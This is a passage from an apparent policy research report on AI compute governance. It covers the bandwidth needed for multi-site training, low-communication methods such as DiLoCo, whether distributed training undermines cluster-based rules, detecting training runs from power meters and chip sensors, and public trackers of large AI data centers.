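| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times in every layer | The fastest, within a server or rack |
| Expert | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's data, to its experts and back, in every layer that has experts | Fast links to many chips |

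Argonne National Laboratory's course on training language models (2026) says data parallelism takes almost no extra work, because it needs no changes to the model, and calls tensor parallelism "chatty". *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the traffic. In a model whose layers are 16,000 values wide, a text of 8,000 tokens produces 128 million outputs per layer, or 256 megabytes at 16 bits each. Pipeline parallelism sends that amount from one group of layers to the next. Tensor parallelism combines arrays of that size several times in every layer, so in a 100-layer model it moves hundreds of times as much data as one pipeline link does.

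Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since Llama 4. Li and colleagues report that Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, and uses pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. Chips can send the gradients for one layer while calculating those for another, so the slower links between buildings add little time. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings.

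### How fast the links are

The fastest links are inside the rack. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, each of a rack's 72 chips has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). That figure counts both directions, so each chip can send 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbps). Between racks, each chip gets 800 Gbps. The AI company Imbue gave each GPU in a cluster of 4,088 H100s its own 400 Gbps port. Between buildings, Meta provides a third to an eighth of the bandwidth that the chips could use if they all sent data at once.

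All the chips at a site share its long-distance links. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that in October 2026 WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centers 83 km apart as one GPU cluster. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the link's bandwidth as 136,000 Gbps. If each site had 28,500 chips, each chip's share would be less than 5 Gbps.

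### Exchanging gradients between two sites

Suppose a developer splits the 57,000 H100s from the earlier 100 MW example equally between two sites and uses them to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Each training step processes 60 million tokens, close to the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3.

1. A step takes 6 × 500 × 10⁹ × 60 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
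2. At 20% of their 8-bit peak, the chips together do 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a step takes about 8 seconds.
3. At 16 bits per gradient, each site has to send the other 8,000 gigabits after every step.

The second link in the table is a single wavelength (color) of light in an optical fiber. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) calculates that it could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 km.

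| Link | Bandwidth | Time to exchange gradients | Compared with the 8-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber's 83 km link | 136,000 Gbps | 0.06 seconds | Less than 1% |
| One wavelength over 1,000 km | 830 Gbps | 10 seconds | 1.2 times as long |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbps | 13 minutes | 100 times as long |
| Home internet connection | 0.1 Gbps | 22 hours | 10,000 times as long |

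A 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 560,000 of these steps and take 51 days without the exchanges. WhiteFiber's link would add at most nine hours, while the business connection would add 14 years. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fiber in 5 milliseconds.

Mixture-of-experts models need faster links because they do less arithmetic per token but still must synchronize all their parameters. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, so the same step would take 0.4 seconds. Synchronization could add 16% to that time even over WhiteFiber's link. Li and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism becomes the better choice between buildings as the number of experts grows.

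Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much larger case, a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each step in training the 72-trillion-parameter model takes about 5 seconds. Exchanging the gradients in less than a quarter of a second would require 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power, because a distributed run is more complicated and has more points of failure.

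### Company networks between distant sites

Microsoft built its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, to work on the same training job. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that spreading the work across locations gives the company access to more land and power. A dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber links its AI sites, and Microsoft plans to add more sites across the United States.

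In November 2025, Microsoft described the two sites as connected. But the Wisconsin site officially started operating only in June 2026, according to *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews. The 2025 announcement is therefore good evidence of the link but not of a large training run across it. It also doesn't give the link's bandwidth, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Fairwater.

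According to Epoch AI, Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, attributes the spread of training beyond single data centers to limits on power and cooling. If that is right, the sites with the tightest power limits are also the most likely to share a training run with other sites.

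### What outsiders can see of a network

Switches and cables are mostly indoors or underground, so satellite images that show a site's cooling equipment reveal almost nothing about its network. Purchases can reveal more. Connecting 57,000 chips at 400 Gbps each would take at least 445 of the 51,200 Gbps switches that Epoch AI prices at about $20,000 each, plus more to link those switches together. A supplier's sales records could show an order that large, though not necessarily which building it was for. A link between sites is harder to notice, because one like WhiteFiber's could need as few as three such switches at each end.

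Fiber routes are also weak evidence of bandwidth. Construction permits can show where a company is laying new cable, but Microsoft also reused fiber it had acquired years earlier. WhiteFiber uses 12 strands of dark fiber, which is installed cable that its owner isn't using. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of strands can carry 51,200 Gbps, enough to exchange the example's gradients in 0.16 seconds. An analyst who finds a cable between two sites therefore has to allow that they might be able to run a training job together.

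Microsoft gave Fairwater two stories so that it could place racks above one another and shorten the cables between them. An unusually compact hall could therefore indicate that the designers cared about communication speed, but expensive land could also explain it.

Company disclosures and inspections provide the most detail. Meta's engineers published their bandwidth ratios and traffic shares, but most companies have little reason to do so. Inspectors could count network ports and trace cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes inspections that focus on counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are. These inspections could begin immediately, but only with the operator's cooperation.

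### Why a fast network doesn't prove training

Running a large model also requires fast links. At 16 bits per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model takes a terabyte of memory, and each chip in a Fairwater rack has about a fifth of a terabyte. Serving the model would therefore take at least six chips, which would constantly exchange data through tensor or expert parallelism.

A fast network across the whole site is stronger evidence of training. For inference, an operator can run many separate copies of the model that hardly need to communicate, so it would have little reason to buy 800 Gbps per chip between thousands of racks for a site that only served customers. But the network doesn't show what the site is doing on a given day. Microsoft designed Fairwater for both training and inference, and a company may pay for the faster network just so it can do either.

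Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training. They would allow fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips but severely limit data entering or leaving the group. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens per second at 32 bits per token, the group's output would need about 4 megabits per second (Mbps). At that speed, sending the gradients of the 500-billion-parameter model once would take 23 days. The limit would have to be higher for images or video, and inspectors would need to check that nobody had added another cable.

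### Training with less communication

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for a set number of steps, then sends only the overall change in its weights. A central program averages the changes from all sites, updates the shared model and sends it back.

Suppose the sites in the example communicate every 24 steps and use 4 bits per value, as a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, does. They would have to send 2,000 gigabits every 192 seconds, or about 10 Gbps. Conventional training would need about 1,000 Gbps to exchange gradients within an 8-second step. Streaming DiLoCo also sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't wait for one large transfer.

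This saving has a drawback, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes to averaging model copies that have drifted apart. Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy, unless several sites split one copy and send layer outputs over the slow link.

It is still uncertain how far the updates can be compressed. In Reddy's simulations, a small language model tolerated 1 bit per value early in training, while a tiny network trained to completion needed 5 bits.

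The latest evidence from a large company is Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that lets sites continue training when another site is slow or has failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. In simulations with eight data centers, the method required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Average benchmark scores were almost the same, at 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional training.

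Companies may also adopt the method because it loses less time to chip failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. In the simulation, conventional training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips, compared with 88% for training with eight independent groups. The method can also combine chips of different generations, so sites with different hardware can share a training run.

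These experiments are still far below frontier scale. The largest dense model in the paper's quality comparison had 9 billion parameters and took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 200 times less than a recent frontier run. Covenant-72B was a collaboration over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes such community projects from distributed training across several clusters. Distributed training should be considerably easier for a company with its own sites and fiber.

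### How far this weakens limits on clusters

A rule that applies only to large clusters may miss a developer who uses many small ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) at 16-bit precision, the strictest registration limit in the proposals Rahman reviewed. The sites communicate over 100 Mbps internet connections, and the developer has about two years to finish training.

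| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient single-cluster run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column already allows for the inefficiency of distributed training. For example, the 34 sites in the second row would actually perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so they would cross a limit on total operations sooner than the table suggests. The last column also allows for small sites having too little memory for the best model size, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman considers the memory adjustment too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models to save on inference.

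The study makes a strong case that small clusters can pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, but a much weaker one for 10²⁶. Cost rises more than a hundredfold between the second and fourth rows, while quality-adjusted compute only triples. The last row's 75,000 H100s could do the same training in about 39 days if they were in one building and ran at 20% utilization. Even spread out, they would need over 100 MW of IT power in total, so the developer would be hiding a large data center's load, split into thousands of pieces.

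The largest cases are the least certain because Rahman fitted the model's efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes unlimited fresh training data. The configurations in the table only just reach their targets in two years, so a six-month run would need at least four times the hardware, although Rahman argues that the configurations would exceed the relevant limits even in six months.

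Bandwidth restrictions would have to be very tight to stop such a developer. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million with 100 Mbps connections, $119 million with 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion with 10 Mbps. Rahman rejects limits on ordinary internet connections as impractical, and expects encrypted traffic to reveal little. A physical limit at known data centers, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, seems more realistic, but it can't restrict sites that nobody has found. Rahman instead recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites and adding a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. The memory limit alone would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%.

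Rules that define a cluster by its network have a similar weakness. A US reporting rule proposed under a 2023 executive order covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and links above 300 Gbps. Two clusters of almost 50,000 H100s each could have stayed below the 10²⁰ limit, counting 8-bit operations, while training together over the 10 Gbps link in the DiLoCo example. That link would also be within the 25 Gbps limit in one treaty draft.

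*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that continued progress in distributed training could make frontier runs hard to detect physically within a decade. This is plausible for runs spread over thousands of small sites. Linking several 100 MW sites hides the size of the run, but each site is still detectable.

### From one site's power to the largest possible run

One site's power limits only the arithmetic done there, so an upper limit for a training run has to add up every site that the developer could use for it:

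largest run = efficiency × (compute of site 1 + compute of site 2 + …)

The fiber network Epoch AI describes would keep efficiency above about 95% of a single cluster's. In Rahman's simulations of small sites with slow connections, efficiency ranged from 15% to 80%.

Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles apart, and SemiAnalysis reports that Google has been upgrading the area's fiber. Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) add up to 639,000 H100e, almost twice the largest of the three. Treating each site as a separate cluster could therefore underestimate Google's largest possible training run by nearly half, even before counting its other sites.

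The same applies to the earlier finding that a 10²⁸ FLOP run would take nearly six years at a 100 MW site. Twenty such sites running at 95% efficiency could finish it in under four months. Ruling out a run of that size therefore requires a complete list of the developer's sites, including any it rents, or a limit on the total number of chips it could have.

In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) stress that linking sites doesn't add chips. They estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100e operating at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. A single run using all of Europe's chips for 100 days at 20% utilization, with no downtime or loss from distance, would have reached about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4.

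## Can a power meter tell training from other computing?

The combined capacity of a developer's sites limits the size of the training run they could support, but the same sites could spend the whole year running inference for customers. Their substations, cooling towers and cables would look the same either way, though their electricity use could differ because training and inference draw power in different patterns. Recording the difference requires a meter that reads at least twice a second, far more often than ordinary billing meters do.

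### Why training power rises and falls

In a training run, the chips draw close to their maximum power while they calculate, then wait for each other while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chip's power can drop almost to its idle level during the exchange. Depending on the job, these drops can happen more than once a second or only once every tens of seconds. The team, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded a large job on H100 servers and found that most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).

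Because all the chips wait at the same time, their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each chip drops from 700 W to about 100 W, and losses in the power supplies turn that 600 W drop into 667 W at the grid. The problem became widely known in 2024, when Meta reported that power use across a data center could jump by tens of megawatts during training runs like Llama 3.1's.

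The depth of the swings is less certain. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that GPU power stayed steady while a model was training and dropped only when the system saved a checkpoint, a backup copy of the model. Developers try to overlap communication with calculation, which makes the drops shallower. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a drop of about 30%, much less than the 86% in the H100 example.

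*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the best public measurements. The researchers recorded power every tenth of a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. While the servers trained an image generator, their combined power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW, with the widest swings when training paused to test the model. The swings grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when all the servers work in step.

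### Why inference is less regular

Requests to a trained model arrive at irregular times and vary in length. An inference server adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones after every step, so its workload keeps changing. When Vercellino and colleagues sent 25 requests a second to a 70-billion-parameter model, the server's power leveled off at about 2.8 kW, 80% of its rated maximum, with occasional sudden drops.

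The power draw of separate inference servers fluctuates independently, so the fluctuations partly cancel out. The combined fluctuation grows with the square root of the number of servers when they are independent, but in direct proportion to that number when they are synchronized. If 10,000 servers each fluctuate by 1 kW, the total fluctuates by about 100 kW when they are independent and by 10 MW when they are synchronized.

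### How operators smooth the swings

Large regular swings can damage the grid by matching the natural frequency of a long transmission line or a generator's shaft. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations in the grid that stopped only when the operators disconnected it. Choukse and colleagues put the source at about 200 MW and warn that the swings of future training jobs could be much larger. They compare three remedies:

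- Software can give the chips extra work whenever their power drops. In tests this slowed training by less than 5%.
- Nvidia's GB200 systems can hold each chip above a minimum power level. In a simulation based on the recorded job, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rating increased energy use by 10.5%.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the low-power phase and discharge during the high-power one, which avoids wasting energy on unnecessary work.

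The first two remedies also inflate estimates of compute, because the extra energy does no useful training. In the GB200 example, converting the metered energy into FLOP would overestimate the run's compute by up to about a tenth.

A newer proposal, in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), is to delay the start of each job by a few seconds so that the peaks of different jobs don't coincide. This needs no extra work from the chips and no extra storage, but it works only at sites that run several jobs, so it wouldn't help with one run that fills the building.

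Smoothing is probably the biggest practical obstacle to detecting training from outside, because honest operators have good reasons to smooth their power draw. Nvidia's power floor leaves some of the rhythm, since a chip's power can still vary by 20% of its rating. Energy storage in the racks could remove nearly all of the rhythm from the building's meter readings. An inspector would then need a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

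### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter at the building could find this rhythm without the operator's help. They simulated a facility where one large job used 90% of the AI computing power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. The training steps repeated between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second.

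The steps of a real training run don't repeat at a constant frequency, because one overheating chip or congested cable can slow every step for hours. A search for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore soon fails. In the simulation, such a search found 98% of runs with a steady frequency, but only 23% of runs whose frequency typically varied by 0.4 Hz.

The authors therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

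1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how much the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It compares each frequency with the typical level in that frame.
4. It searches for the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around.

The score of a path is

V = (sum of L − sum of J) ÷ number of frames

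where L is the logarithm of the signal's strength relative to the frame's median, and J is the number of frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next. Training produces a continuous line with a high score. Inference produces scattered bright spots, and a path that jumps between them loses points for each jump. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, and one example of inference scored 0.73.

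With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker detected every undisguised run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. These rates were within 4 percentage points of the best any method could achieve on the same data.

A simple meter is enough. Detection stayed near 100% with two readings a second but fell to 33% with one. Each reading also has to average over half a second or less, because a one-second average covers a whole cycle and mostly erases it. If the meter filters out fast changes before taking readings, it would need about 3.4 readings a second instead of two to cover the full range of frequencies.

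At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a facility with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. The authors therefore combine the windows into one test. Each window contributes a factor, from about 0.5 for the least suspicious score to 35 for a score higher than those of all 5,000 comparison windows without a large training run. The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows with the highest factor are enough, so the test can raise an alarm in as little as ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

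### What the simulation can't settle

All of these readings are synthetic. Ko and Zhu based their model of training power on published measurements, but couldn't test it against a whole facility because companies keep that data private. The model of inference power is weaker, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and haven't compared it with measured power. They made the simulated inference noisier than training, which should make the test harder. But real inference could be more regular than they assume, which would cause more false alarms.

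Some ordinary work is regular. A company might process a large set of documents in identical batches, or use a group of servers only to read users' prompts. Scientific programs can repeat the same calculation at a steady pace, and the power controller on an Nvidia A100 produces its own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. Any of these could set off the tracker, because it detects a repeating schedule without identifying the computation. An inspector could list a building's known rhythms in advance, but only with access to the equipment.

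The tracker's frequency range may also be too narrow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes steps of 1 to 10 seconds, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz. The earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter model on 57,000 H100s takes 8 seconds per step, or 0.125 Hz, which is below the tracker's range. The same step with Beam takes 0.4 seconds, or 2.5 Hz, which is above it. Weaker components of the signal at other frequencies might still reveal such runs, but the tracker wasn't tested for this. The range can be widened by using longer frames for slower rhythms and a faster meter for faster ones.

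### Deliberate disguise

An operator who knows about the meter can change how a training run draws power to disguise it. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 cases. The most effective disguise, which they developed separately, reduced detection to 27% of windows.

Longer observation makes up for much of this. Over a simulated day, the combined test caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. Nearly all of the rest would have escaped no matter how long the inspector watched. Another disguise hid 55% of windows, but within six hours the test caught every run that used it.

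In small-scale experiments, training with the more effective disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result, and training with the other took 267% more. Careful tuning reduced the 93% to 81%. With an 81% overhead, an operator would get little more than half as much training from the same site.

These overheads are much less certain for a frontier run. The test model had 30 million parameters and took about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, over a billion times less than a recent frontier model. The comparison also covered only a limited number of disguises, so one with a lower overhead may exist.

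### Sensors on the chip's own supply

A sensor next to the chip can detect details that are lost in the building's total power reading. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software needed five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

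The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power when it updated the model's weights. Power dips because the update depends mostly on memory speed, and inference has no such phase. The dip occurs even on a single chip, while the rhythm in the building's power depends on many chips waiting for each other. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power of one A100 by only about 0.4%.

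Training was harder to disguise at this level. After learning from other disguises, the software detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An additional rule designed for the fourth disguise raised that figure to at least 98%, but the rule may do less well against a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

Chips also report their own power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these measurements, read once a second. The method needs no new equipment, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls and could falsify.

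| Sensor | Readings per second | Tested on | Result without the hardest disguises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own counters | 1 | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy | Operator could falsify the readings |
| Probe on the chip's supply | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Needs access to each monitored chip |
| Meter at the building | 2 or more | Simulated facility | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | No test on a real facility |

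The probe may be less accurate on new workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings from an H200. One version classified all of the prompt-reading phase of inference as training. The other made that mistake in 2.4% of cases but missed one hidden training run completely.

Kimpson proposes recording the electrical current while a chip does the work its operator has declared, then raising an alarm when the current looks different. This method doesn't need examples of forbidden training. In a test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during real inference is still uncertain. The test also used a single small model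 on one chip.

The method depends on a clean reference recording. If the recording is wrong, the monitor can miss hidden training without warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, and programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying workloads from power draw would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer experiments are more encouraging, but none has tested a cluster of real chips with an outside meter. For a 100 MW site, inspectors would have to choose between a few meters on the main supply and up to 57,000 probes.

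### How much computation could a known site hide?

Detecting a rhythm doesn't show how much training took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how many hidden operations could fit into a facility's energy record. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the operator really did the declared work. The record looks suspicious only if it exceeds the most energy that the declared work could have needed:

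hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on an A100 give the values. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly depending on the numbers being multiplied. The cheapest hidden operation, on 8-bit integers, took at least 0.51 picojoules. The chip's overhead power was uncertain by 41 W. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if the operator declares 42% of that:

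1. The declared work is 131 trillion operations each second.
2. Its energy is uncertain by 131 trillion × 1.09 picojoules, or 143 joules.
3. Overhead adds 41 joules of uncertainty, for a total of 184 joules.
4. At 0.51 picojoules each, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations.

The result is 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the A100 does 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Without a meter, the limit would be 200%, so the meter rules out only a little.

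The 116% figure is a worst case that may be impossible to reach, because it assumes that every uncertainty favors the operator at once. The authors created two workloads that used the same total energy, even though one included hidden operations equal to 41% of capacity. The limit for an A100 is therefore between 41% and 116%, provided the inspector knows the declared number format. Without that knowledge, the energy per declared operation could vary 25-fold.

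More information can tighten the limit considerably:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Limit on hidden operations |
|---|---|
| Only the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work costs as much per operation as the AI model layers tested | 7.1% |
| The chip never cools to its lowest idle power | 5.9% |

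Each row includes the conditions above it. The second row requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors can't currently measure independently. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work reduces the limit only to about 100%.

The paper also argues that hidden training would probably use 16-bit numbers, which would lower the first limit to 66%. This assumption is reasonable for an A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode, but weaker for newer chips, since 8-bit training is probably now standard for frontier models.

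At their 16-bit peak, the 57,000 H100s in the 100 MW example could do 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the A100 percentages applied to them, the energy record would be consistent with up to about 5.7 × 10²⁶ hidden operations under the weakest conditions and 2.9 × 10²⁵ under the strictest. Even the stricter limit couldn't exclude a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The real limit could be looser, because the percentages come from tests on single chips and a building's meter also includes cooling and power-conversion losses.

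### A monthly bill, a 15-minute meter and a fast meter

A monthly electricity bill gives the average load. At the power levels measured at Brookhaven, the servers in the 100 MW example would use about 10 gigawatt-hours in 30 days if they were idle and 41 if they trained continuously. A bill near 10 would rule out a month-long run on the whole site. One near 41 would show that the chips were busy, but a month of heavy inference could use as much electricity. A figure in between could mean that half the chips ran all month or that all of them ran for half the month.

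According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual power use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute meter gives 2,880 readings in 30 days, enough to show when a site started up, how high its load went and when it stopped. It can't show the repeated power swings of training, because each reading averages about 900 one-second cycles. A regular 30 MW swing would change the readings by about 10 kW at most.

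Daily patterns in power use are also unreliable evidence. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, power rose during the day and fell at night both at an inference site and at a site running many training and fine-tuning jobs. The pattern faded at both sites when they were busy most of the time. A steady load for three weeks could come from one long training run or from an inference service with more customers than it could handle.

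Interruptions might be a better sign of training. Beam's training stopped about every five hours and took ten minutes or more to restart, long enough to affect a 15-minute meter reading. Inference servers run separately, so a fault in one would rarely stop the rest. Repeated drops in power across a whole site would suggest training, although nobody appears to have tested this on real meter data.

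A fast meter can show that many chips are working in step, which makes training the most likely explanation if the inspector has ruled out other regular loads. It can also show how long the work lasted, which would help estimate the share of chip time that one run used, the largest uncertainty in converting power to FLOP. The size of the power swing gives only a rough indication of how many chips took part, because a 30 MW swing could come from 100 MW of chips whose power drops by 30% or from 35 MW of chips whose power drops by 86%.

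## How complete and reliable is public tracking of large AI clusters?

Meters and cameras are useful only if the observer knows which buildings to watch. The most detailed public list is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November 2026. Many of the site estimates in earlier sections come from this database, so its gaps and errors affect this report too.

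### One site from discovery to revision

Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Its researchers also find some by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in the same business park in New Albany, Ohio. If a news report names only a county, they search satellite images of the whole county. They found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, after a large patch of freshly cleared land led them to buildings that resembled Amazon's in Indiana.

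SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good site to follow through the rest of the process, because several kinds of evidence overlap. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives these stages:

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing next to an existing building | None |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | – |
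| October 19, 2025 | Turbines across the state line that looked connected | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | A nearly complete bank of air-cooled condensers | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | The first bank running and a second half built | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | A half-finished roof on a third building | 946 MW |

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, provides an independent check on the chiller count. It reports a count of 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and also puts their capacity at roughly 200 MW.

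The IT power figures rely heavily on SpaceX's IPO prospectus, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power and adds its usual 14% for switches and other equipment, which gives 239 MW. The same method gives 946 MW for June, based on about 830 MW of "compute power".

Epoch AI also estimated that in June the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. It regards these estimates as good support for its figure. But if SpaceX's "compute power" already included the switches, the site had 830 MW of IT power, and the two estimates would fit that number at least as well.

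In late November, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW, which moved the site from second to first place in IT power. The increase could reflect new equipment, new evidence or both. Cleanview reports that the site had no utility power and about 1.3 GW of turbines in mid-May. An IT load of 1,246 MW needs about 1.5 GW in total even at a peak PUE of 1.2, so if the new figure is right, SpaceX must have added generating capacity since May.

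### How the trackers differ

| Tracker | Size | Main evidence | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data centers | 99 sites | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Free | Following the largest AI sites |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | Over 500 clusters | Company statements and media reports | Free | Long-term trends |
| SemiAnalysis | 5,000 facilities | Property records, permits, power use, records requests, satellite images | Paid | Forecasts for businesses |
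| Federation of American Scientists | 2 case studies | Satellite images | Free | Testing what images can verify |

The GPU clusters database continues the dataset that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025. According to Epoch AI, it relies mostly on company disclosures, while the newer data center database allows capacity to be verified independently. Epoch AI last updated the GPU clusters database in March 2026.

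SemiAnalysis tracks about 50 times as many facilities as Epoch AI and uses software to scan satellite images, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). Its coverage is therefore probably much better, but it includes ordinary data centers, and only paying clients can examine the estimates. SemiAnalysis says it used its data to identify Oracle's large AI contracts many months before they were announced. Outsiders can't check how often its other predictions failed.

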